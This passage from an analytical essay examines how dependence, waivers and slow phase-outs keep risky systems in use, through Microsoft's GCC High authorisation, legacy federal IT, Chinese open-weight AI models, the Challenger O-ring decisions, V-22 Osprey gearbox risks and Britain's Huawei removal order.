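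One reason not to refuse, according to the same summary, was that refusal "would impact multiple agencies" already using GCC High. The team judged that authorisation with conditions for continued oversight would be a "better value". FedRAMP authorised the service on 26 December 2024. In an attached cover report, it listed deficiencies, noted unknown risks and urged agencies to review the material carefully.

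Replying publicly for Microsoft in *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting "flawed" and says the authorisation followed a comprehensive review by the Justice Department, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. He adds that plans to deal with remaining items are standard, and that officials at each agency make the final decision to accept the risk. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it never received the 2024 team's criticisms and that it has met the conditions of the authorisation. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had been significantly reformed and that the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, rather than to decide whether a service is secure enough.

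The decision looks weak even by the GSA's modest standard, because the reviewers had concluded that the gaps impaired anyone's ability to make informed decisions about risk. Lorimer is right, though, that authorisation with unfinished items is common. FedRAMP left the judgement to agencies that often lack the staff to make it and so rely on the supplier and the assessors the supplier pays. Oversight has also become harder for FedRAMP itself. By March 2026, after cuts by the Trump administration, it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

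None of this proves that GCC High was insecure, or that agencies had a safer alternative. Sending the Justice Department back to its old data centres could have made matters worse. That is a good reason to let existing users stay, but FedRAMP's decision also allowed new agencies to join. A better compromise would have been to close the service to new agencies until Microsoft supplied the missing evidence. That would have stopped the eventual cost of switching from growing and given Microsoft a strong commercial reason to cooperate. FedRAMP might have needed new rules to do this, since it designed its authorisations for any agency to reuse.

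One unknown risk came to light in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had engineers in China servicing its government cloud, including GCC High. The department barred non-citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using engineers in China for this work.

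### Faster reviews and cheap offers

FedRAMP has since tried to shorten its reviews. Will (2026) reported in November, in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, that the AI company Perplexity had become the first to complete the full version of a faster process at the level closest to the old "moderate" category. A faster review gives a product less time to spread before FedRAMP decides whether to refuse it. But speed helps only if reviewers still look closely enough to find reasons to refuse, and people who had worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp.

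Low prices can also make products spread faster. Economists who study switching costs expect sellers to offer new customers a bargain and make the money back once leaving has become expensive. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares the Trump administration's 2025 deals for cheap AI tools with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered federal customers after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and draws the lesson that there is no such thing as a free lunch. An agency weighing such an offer should therefore count the cost of leaving as part of the price.

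### Old software that agencies cannot switch off

Lock-in doesn't require an unfinished review. An agency can also become dependent on a system that was perfectly acceptable when it was new.

For GAO's *Information Technology* (2025), auditors asked 24 large federal agencies to name the three old systems that most needed modernising, and received 69 names. They scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age, running costs and security risk, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. These were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Two process taxes. Another helps run dams and power plants, and its manufacturers no longer support any of its hardware or software.

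Seven of the 11 systems had known security vulnerabilities that only modernisation could fix. The agencies reported these weaknesses themselves, so they were plainly still relying on systems they knew were vulnerable. This is often defensible, since the Treasury, for example, cannot stop processing taxes while it waits for new software. Some agencies had taken interim measures. One said it kept a system that could no longer receive updates disconnected from the internet and the department's network. That is sensible if the system can work alone, but many systems have to exchange data with others.

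In a similar exercise in 2019, GAO flagged ten systems as the most critical. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them. One of the other seven had no completion date, and the Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish another in 2035. The ten came from a list of 65, of which agencies had completed 28. They had therefore finished 30% of the most critical systems and 45% of the rest (25 of 55). With only ten systems in the critical group, the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the most important systems were also the hardest to replace.

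### Why replacement stalls

The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their 2025 technology budgets, on running and maintaining what they already had. An agency usually has to keep the old system going while it builds the new one, so it pays for both for several years. The old system also tends to cost more each year, which leaves less money for its replacement.

Extra funding has helped less than one might hope. Congress set up the Technology Modernization Fund to pay for replacements, partly to make government technology more efficient, and added $1 billion to it in 2021. According to GAO, 24 of the projects it supported were expected to save about $756 million but had saved only $14.8 million by December 2023. Savings are an incomplete measure, because some projects may mainly improve security and others may save money later, but the return so far is poor.

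Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages, such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer people know. Agencies may have to pay a premium for staff who do. The same staff are probably needed to work out what the old code does before anyone can reproduce it, so maintaining a system leaves them less time to help replace it.

Past failures to replace old systems give managers another reason for caution. GAO's *Federal Efforts to Update Old IT are Years Behind Schedule* (2025) describes three unsuccessful attempts by the Department of Veterans Affairs to replace its health records system between 2001 and 2018. The department paused a fourth in 2023, after installing the new system at five medical centres, because clinicians and patients said it did not meet their expectations. The work has since resumed. *Dems demand answers on EHRM contract rise* (Will, 2026) reported in October 2026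 that the ceiling on the contract had nearly tripled to $27 billion, though the department says it had told Congress the estimated total cost a year earlier. The FAA failed in 2018 to replace the equipment air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots, and it expects its second attempt to last until 2035.

A manager who knows this history may reasonably doubt that a replacement will arrive on time or work well. But delay makes the next attempt harder because the equipment ages and the people who understand it retire.

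GAO mainly recommends better planning. It says a plan should at least set milestones, describe the work, and explain what will happen to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had plans that did all this, and two had no plan. Without the last element, an agency may build a new system and still keep running the old one. The Internal Revenue Service had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of the 107 systems identified for retirement by December 2023.

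Since 2016 GAO has also urged the White House budget office to make agencies identify the systems they need to replace. The office said in 2024 that it would issue no further guidance, and in 2025 that it planned some action. GAO turned to Congress and suggested a law requiring agencies to write modernisation plans. GAO reported that Congress had not acted as of February 2026.

Such a law would probably help, but GAO's follow-up suggests that planning is not enough. In 2019 GAO told eight agencies to complete their plans for the most critical systems. All eight had done so by April 2024, yet ten months later seven of the ten systems still had not been modernised. Agencies also need money for the years when the old and new systems run together, and staff who understand the old one.

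### Chinese AI models in American products

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, adapt it and run it on their own servers, so these models can spread without a contract, a payment or any notice to the developer. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their warning that removing these models once they have become established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

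The chairmen object partly because, they say, the suppliers increasingly answer to the Chinese government. They also argue that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. But they can only recommend restrictions, so companies that keep using the models are not defying an order. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the situation with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional committee warned against it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker.

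The companies that the committees investigated already use the models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the developers nothing. The committees accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

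The evidence suggests that a single company could remove a model much faster than the Huawei comparison implies. DoorDash estimated that it could need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. The chairmen's foreword likewise refers to "months of work" to replace models built from Chinese originals. Sending the same requests to a different model is often easy. Replacement takes longer when engineers have adjusted other software to suit one model's outputs, because they have to adjust and test that software again.

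Finding the models could take longer than replacing them. Anyone can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the original. Spending records are little help because the download is free. To remove every copy from sensitive work, a government would have to ask companies which models they use, and many of those companies would have to ask their suppliers. This might well take years across a whole economy, although the committees have evidence from only three companies, which is not enough to establish that.

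The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a record of which models a product contains and where they came from. They concede that American developers do not yet offer an open-weight alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility, so an immediate ban would leave some companies worse off. The bill of materials would be useful even to those who think the chairmen exaggerate the danger. Engineers can record which model a product uses with relatively little effort when they install it, and a company that has also tested a substitute would know whether removing the model would take hours or months.

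## How waivers and uneventful use weaken a warning

Lock-in is only one reason a warning may fail to stop a system's use. NASA owned and flew the Space Shuttle itself, and in July 1985 one of its managers formally barred further launches because of a fault in the booster rockets. He then waived the bar for each of the next six flights. On the following flight, on 28 January 1986, a booster seal failed, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing all seven people on board.

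### Rising damage and rising limits

Workers assembled each booster from steel sections. Two rubber seals called O-rings kept burning gas from escaping through each joint, with the second as a backup to the first. A layer of putty shielded them from the heat. A similar pair sealed the joint with the exhaust nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

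The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the fault in the booster joints back to a pressure test in 1977. Thiokol had predicted that pressure would close the joints, but they opened slightly. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Ray drafted two further memos, which his branch chief signed and which went to Marshall's chief engineer for the boosters, but the Commission found no reply.

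In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once a joint had opened. NASA's rules required most Shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so the boosters now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two Shuttle managers told the Commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied it. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

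The damage then grew worse, and so did the amount that NASA would accept.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The next flight's readiness review did not consider it |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Engineers calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches; a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so flights continued |
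| January 1985, at 53°F the coldest launch so far | Soot got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its backup lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint |

The margin in 1984 was about 5%. Officials later claimed a "safety factor of three", because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He pointed out that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load has no safety factor, because the crack means that the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

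### What the waiver procedure required

Under Marshall's written definition, a launch constraint was a serious open problem that blocked launches until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, could impose and waive the constraint. He told the Commission that before each flight, his team had to present data on whether the latest damage was within its previous experience and whether the earlier analysis still held.

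Mulloy's version was much easier to satisfy than the written rule, because engineers had to show only that the problem was no worse than what they had already seen, rather than that it would not recur. Each damaged ring that came back from a safe flight could also widen the range of damage that would pass. Hot gas eroded nozzle rings on four of the six flights for which he waived the constraint.

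Mulloy did have a technical argument. His team had concluded that the ring that failed in April 1985 could never have sealed, and that the leak test had not revealed this because the putty held back the test air. Doubling the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch would push air through the putty and expose a bad ring. But the air also left holes in the putty through which jets of hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% to 56% when NASA first raised the test pressure, and to 88% at the highest setting. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew that the test could cause such damage, but they accepted this in order to check the seal.

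Completing the procedure made people feel that the flight was safe, partly because it took real work. Engineers compiled damage histories, ran tests and defended their calculations to colleagues. Thiokol then certified in writing that its boosters were ready, and managers at three higher levels reviewed the flight in turn, where they could take reassurance from the signatures of those below them.

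Much of the detail did not reach the most senior reviewers, however. After the cold flight of January 1985, an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern was cut to one page for the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature. The Commission found no reference to the launch constraint or its waivers in any of the readiness briefings, so the most senior reviewers did not know about the waivers and could hardly question them.

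Five days before Challenger's last launch, staff marked the O-ring problem closed in Marshall's problem-tracking system. Marshall had wanted to clear old problems from its list, and in December 1985 Thiokol formally asked it to close this one, although a team was still looking for a repair. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he had rejected the request and that staff had closed the problem by mistake.

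### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. In flight, a ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol's engineers had tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal around it moves. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

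That evening, by telephone, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the call from the participants' testimony. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might then have to wait until April. Some evidence supported him. Soot had also passed a ring on an October flight at 75°F, and rings had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, though neither test used a real joint.

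Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not quantify the danger when Marshall asked him to. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, and one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. Contractors normally had to prove that they were ready, but Lund later explained that this time "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

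As at Davis-Besse, those who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. They could not prove that the seal would fail, because no Shuttle had flown in such cold. The Commission asked four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the Shuttle programme, whether they had heard about Thiokol's objections before the launch, and none had.

### What 24 safe flights could show

Mulloy's 24 flights sound like strong evidence, but a run of successes says little about rare failures. If every flight has the same chance *p* of disaster, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

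> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 24 flights the bound is 3/24, or one in eight. This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, so the true rate may be far lower.

| True rate of disaster | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 4% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

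The last two rows match the estimates Feynman collected. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000, or one loss in some 300 years of daily launches. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have considered the managers' figure only 56% likely after 24 successful flights. NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights to support the managers' figure from its flight record alone.

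Estimates of the failure rate for the Shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300 and their managers 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, so the disagreement wasn't only between engineers and managers. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring that rate below 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, a rate of 1 in 68, even though it had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger.

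Counting safe flights also ignores whether the rings came back damaged. The night before the launch, managers compared temperatures only among flights with ring damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. Heat had damaged the rings between booster sections on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. There had also been no earlier launches near freezing, the temperature expected for this one.

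### Three explanations

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Vaughan concluded that the supposed rule violations at NASA mostly followed the agency's own procedures, including those for waivers. She had set out to find misconduct and searched the Commission's report for broken rules, which she regarded as essential to misconduct, according to her account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process in which people gradually accept a known departure from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers recognise the danger and proceed because they expect to gain more than they lose.

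The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan suggested another possibility in a 1977 paper about organisations in general. Organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them to, then keep those procedures from interfering with daily work. Meyer and Rowan called the lasting gap between official rules and practice *decoupling*. We would expect different internal records under each of the three explanations.

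| Explanation | Records one would expect |
|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Open technical arguments that the system is safe, with limits that loosen as damage grows |
| Knowing calculation | Comparisons of the cost of delay with the cost of an accident; private alarm alongside public reassurance |
| Decoupling | Complete paperwork that does not match practice; findings that change nothing |

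Normalization fits most of the Shuttle record before mid-1985. Engineers and managers argued openly that the damage was tolerable and revised their limits to allow it. Weeks remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Feynman found a similar drift in the standards for the main engines. The FAA treats a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. By that definition, no engine had failed.

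But some people still did not see the damage as normal. Ray had been objecting since 1977. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the seals could cause a "catastrophe of the highest order". Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should stop shipping motors, though he admitted he had not told the right people.

Decoupling better explains why formal action achieved so little. In April 1984 NASA's deputy administrator ordered a review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan within weeks, but the final answer did not come until August 1985. Documents at both Thiokol and Marshall continued to list the seal as having a working backup long after NASA had decided that it did not. The Rogers Commission also found that nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the telephone conference before the launch.

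There is less evidence that managers knowingly traded safety for other goals. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "to accommodate a major customer", and Mulloy was plainly worried about delay. No document in the Commission's account shows a manager weighing the crew's lives against the schedule, but this is weak evidence that none did, because people who make such a trade rarely write it down. Feynman could not decide whether managers quoted a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 to protect NASA's funding or because they believed it. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission as finding that managers had known "or should have known" of the hazard, which leaves open whether they did know.

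Normalization therefore seems to best explain how the damage became acceptable, and decoupling seems to best explain why the launch constraint did not stop any launches. This matters for prevention because heavier penalties might deter a manager who knowingly gambles but would do little to change the behavior of one who sincerely believes the seal is safe. That second manager needs a limit that cannot be changed without new evidence, and a reviewer who has not spent years getting used to the damage.

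NASA already had something close to this for the Shuttle's flight software. Feynman found that an independent group tested each new version as a sceptical customer would, and that any error it found led to a careful study of the cause. He saw no sign that standards were slipping there, despite the same flight schedule. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, which they considered unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history.

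### The V-22 Osprey

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In June 2025 the US Marine Corps had 348 Ospreys, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29, according to *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky's (2026) testimony to Congress on a GAO investigation.

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima after a gearbox failed, killing all eight people on board. Three accidents within 18 months had already killed 12. Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay* (2024) suggests that the crew had little awareness of the risk and were committed to completing the flight. They had not received all the information the military held. The office that manages the aircraft for all three services had assessed the gearbox's dangers but had not shared its findings widely. Gearboxes contain detectors that warn of metal chips in the oil,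 and until this crash pilots had considerable discretion over how to respond, according to The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication*.

The services grounded the whole Osprey fleet for more than three months. Flights resumed in March 2024, although the gearboxes still had no permanent repair. *US, Japanese forces to resume Osprey flights in Japan after crash* (Yamaguchi, 2024) reported that crews in Japan at first had to stay near their bases. The services had also grounded Ospreys earlier over a clutch that could slip and violently re-engage, and FlightGlobal notes that they lifted those groundings without finding a mechanical solution.

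Later in 2024, another gear failed on an Air Force Osprey in New Mexico, though the crew's actions limited the damage. Investigators blamed impurities in the metal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap* (2026) counts 22 cases of cracked gears since 2006. According to The Air Current, tests and earlier in-flight failures had shown that a gearbox can keep working with a cracked gear. As with the O-rings, each failure that did no great harm was evidence both that the design could tolerate damage and that something was wrong with it.

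### Nine years on the list

GAO and the Navy both published reviews of the Osprey in December 2025. GAO examined 28 unresolved risks specific to the aircraft and found that half had been open for about nine years or longer. The Osprey had more unresolved "catastrophic" risks than all but one other aircraft type in the Department of the Navy. The Navy's reviewers found that the programme office had often identified risks without working to resolve them, and that the total risk had been "growing since initial fielding", as quoted in Newsday.

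According to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025), part of the problem was that nobody had a standard for the total risk. An official who looks at one hazard at a time may reasonably accept each of them. But if 28 separate hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a fatal accident in a given year, the chance that at least one of them will is nearly 3%, a risk nobody has agreed to accept.

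Unlike the Shuttle's launch constraint, which NASA's staff closed by mistake, the entries on the Osprey's list of risks stayed open for years. An open entry protects crews only if it restricts flights or requires a repair by a set date. The Navy's reviewers also found that people did not always follow procedures. This looks more like decoupling, but there may also be a practical cause, since maintenance crews told GAO's auditors that they were overstretched.

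### The case for flying

The Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which carried out the Navy's review, maintains that the Osprey is airworthy "under established controls" and is acting on the review's 32 recommendations. Grounding the fleet is disruptive. Loewenson (2024) reported in *How the Osprey grounding affected a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific* that the unit could still carry out its missions without Ospreys, but with more difficulty. The grounding also delayed the Navy's replacement of its older cargo planes with Ospreys, which was nearly complete.

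Supporters also dispute the safety comparison. *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (Laird, 2025) argues that the aircraft's long-run accident record is near the middle for US military aircraft, and that poor funding, weaker training and overworked maintenance crews are raising accident rates across several fleets. GAO's figures partly support this. The Marine Corps version ranked among the ten worst of 21 naval aircraft types in nine of ten years, which could well be near the middle. But the Air Force version had the highest rate of serious accidents among 37 types in five of nine years.

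Accident rates have also risen for both versions. In 2023 and 2024 the Marine Corps averaged 13.9 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, up from 8.6 over the previous eight years, and the Air Force rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7. The recent rates are based on only 18 accidents, so some of the rise may be chance. Human error accounted for 138 of the 242 causes investigators had recorded since the Osprey entered service, and failed equipment for 73, so new gearboxes will solve only part of the problem.

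The Navy's version had no serious accidents from 2021 to 2024. By the 3/*n* rule, the Navy would have needed about 35,000 flight hours without one to show that its version's accident rate was below the Marine Corps's earlier average. That is roughly 1,200 hours for each of the Navy's 29 aircraft, which could take several years.

### When the repairs will arrive

The Navy's review set a target of 2033 for fitting gearboxes with purer steel and 2034 for redesigning the part that connects each gearbox to its engine. Engineers have linked that part to the clutch problem. The first improved gearboxes were due in summer 2025 but were delayed until January 2026, according to The Air Current.

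At a congressional hearing in February 2026, officials gave a much earlier date of 2027 for equipping every Osprey, with 12 gearboxes arriving each month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix*. That date is hard to reconcile with the delivery rate. Each aircraft has two of these gearboxes, so a fleet of 429 needs 858, which would take about six years to deliver. Unless production becomes much faster, the last ones will arrive around the end of 2031. The Marine Corps expects to finish in January 2033, according to Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades*.

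In the meantime, the services are adding equipment that monitors gearbox vibration. Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reports an order for 73 more sets. This is a sensible interim measure if the equipment detects a failing gear early enough for the crew to land. The Marine Corps received its last new Osprey in July 2026 (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*), and the manufacturer expects the type to fly into the 2050s.

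Given that future, repairing the Osprey fleet while flying it is probably better than grounding it for six years. The services' case for flying is strongest for missions that no other aircraft can do, and weaker for routine transport that a helicopter or an ordinary plane could handle. They could set a date after which any Osprey with old gearboxes may fly only the missions that require an Osprey. If repairs ran late, the services would then lose some of their flying, whereas now they can just move the date.

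## What happens after an order to remove

The military services set the Osprey's repair dates themselves and can move them. When an authority orders a system phased out, its operators lose that choice, but they may still rely on the system for years afterward.

Institutions need some of the time they take to carry out a removal order. An operator has to find every unit, raise the money, buy replacements and switch over without cutting off its customers. It should then be able to prove that the old units are gone. Each of these steps has delayed the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks.

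### Britain's view inside Huawei

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. About 40 specialists there searched Huawei's products for weaknesses. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and outside auditors checked each year that it could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. From 2014 an oversight board reported annually to the government's national security adviser. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

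The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". The HCSEC Oversight Board repeated this conclusion in 2017. In 2018, the board said it could give "only limited assurance" because the centre's work had exposed new areas of concern. In 2019, it extended that warning to whether anyone could manage the risks in the long term. Li and Soo reported that it also ruled out interference by the Chinese state as the cause of the defects.

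*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) shows how hard Huawei's equipment was to check in 2019. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, which multiplied the centre's work. The centre also had to confirm that the software running in the networks matched the code its staff had read, which it had done for eight product builds. In fixed-line broadband products, it found critical flaws that forced operators to take "extraordinary action". Huawei introduced another major fault while fixing them.

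The slowest repair involved circuit boards that ran an old operating system, for which normal support was ending. In 2018 the oversight board and the operators called long-term reliance on it unacceptable. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, according to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The report counts only 25% as still to fix because it excludes the other 23%, which had reached the end of their supported life. Those boards are no safer than before unless someone removes them from the network, so the fall from 83% to 25% probably overstates the progress.

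The NCSC argued that discovering so many problems showed the arrangement was working. This is partly right, because operators can patch or shield a flaw they know about, and the NCSC knew of no case in which attackers had exploited these flaws in Britain. Other suppliers' equipment, which no comparable centre examined, may have had undiscovered flaws. But the board gave only limited assurance three years running, and the arrangement set no limit on how many such years were acceptable. The board advised on risk and did not decide whether use should continue. It had no input into the government's 2020 decisions, although the NCSC supplied the technical analysis behind them.

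### Why Britain ordered removal

In January 2020 the UK government chose to restrict Huawei rather than remove it. It advised operators to keep the company out of the core, the part of a network that handles its most critical functions and sensitive data, and to cap Huawei's share of other parts at 35%. That May, the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer buy or make chips that depended on American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer provide enough assurance about some of those products. In July the government announced that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

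Britain responded to years of poor engineering by Huawei with monitoring and limits, and ordered removal only when it expected to be unable to check the equipment. The technical argument may not have been decisive, because American officials had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei. The government later gave further reasons, including Chinese laws that could compel the company to help the state.

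The policy became legally binding more than two years later. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (October 2022) announced that 35 operators had received the order and that two interim deadlines had moved.

| Requirement | Original target | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| No Huawei equipment in mobile networks serving sensitive sites | January 2023 | 28 January 2023 |
| At most 35% of 5G access networks | July 2023 | 31 July 2023 |
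| At most 35% of full-fibre access networks | July 2023 | 31 October 2023 |
| None in the core | January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| No high-speed transmission equipment in the core | December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| None in 5G networks | End of 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

The government also banned operators from installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what they already had. Each operator had one week to list its current and planned use of Huawei equipment, which is feasible for a company that installs its own masts and exchanges.

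### What the British order leaves in place

In the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction*, ministers explained that changing suppliers too quickly could cause outages and that there were few alternative suppliers. Ministers expected more reliable alternatives by 2027. They also expected operators to run short of acceptable spare parts after that date, so waiting longer would also have been risky.

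Until they remove the equipment, operators depend on Huawei for updates and specialist maintenance. The government therefore required operators to have most updates evaluated before installation, and to have skilled staff watch in real time whenever Huawei's employees connect to a network remotely. A long phase-out requires a working relationship with the distrusted supplier, which has less reason to look after a customer it is about to lose.

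An operator can meet a percentage cap without removing anything. Huawei had about 44% of Britain's full-fibre market in 2019. A company that used Huawei equipment to serve 440,000 of its one million homes could bring that share down to 35% by connecting about 260,000 more homes with another supplier's equipment. This would limit the company's dependence on Huawei, which was one of the government's aims, but the original 440,000 homes would be no better protected.

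For full fibre, the order restricts Huawei equipment but lets operators keep what they had already installed, subject to the cap and to security checks. The government considers the risk there more manageable. That judgment is a little awkward because the critical flaws the centre found in 2019 were in fixed-line products. Huawei has since repaired those flaws, but the centre had found no overall improvement in the engineering that produced them.

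### Moved and missed deadlines

The government postponed the core deadline by 11 months and the deadline for the full-fibre cap by three. Some operators had warned that, because of the pandemic and supply shortages, keeping the original dates could lead to outages. The NCSC agreed to the change, but ministers still asked companies to meet the original dates where they could.

BT, which also owns the mobile network EE, missed even the later core deadline. In ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024), BT said that other suppliers' equipment was handling more than 99% of its core traffic and that only the old 2G and 3G services still had to be moved. The remaining Huawei equipment may have posed a larger security risk than its share of traffic suggests, because a machine that carries few calls can still be connected to the rest of the core. Three and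 Virgin Media met the deadline, according to Comms Business, but Three had only a small amount of equipment to replace.

BT faced a possible fine of up to 10% of its revenue, or £100,000 a day. The daily fine alone would have been a weak threat, because a year of it comes to £36.5 million, barely more than BT would save by delaying. BT had estimated the total cost of removing Huawei at £500 million, so at 7% interest, putting off that spending for a year would save £35 million. A fine based on revenue would be far more serious, but the government's public response was mild. It said it would keep working with operators to remove the equipment quickly while minimising disruption.

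Outsiders also have difficulty checking compliance. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, told Fudzilla that its job was to collect information on companies' progress, while the government set and enforced the rules. Ofcom sent ministers its report on the core deadline in March 2024. It refused to release even a summary in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2024), because the law bars it from disclosing information about particular businesses without their consent. The public therefore relies largely on what the companies choose to announce. In December 2026 operators had about 13 months left to remove Huawei from their 5G networks.

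### The American programme

Britain left operators to pay for the removal. The United States offered to reimburse smaller carriers, many of them rural, but took almost five years to provide the money.

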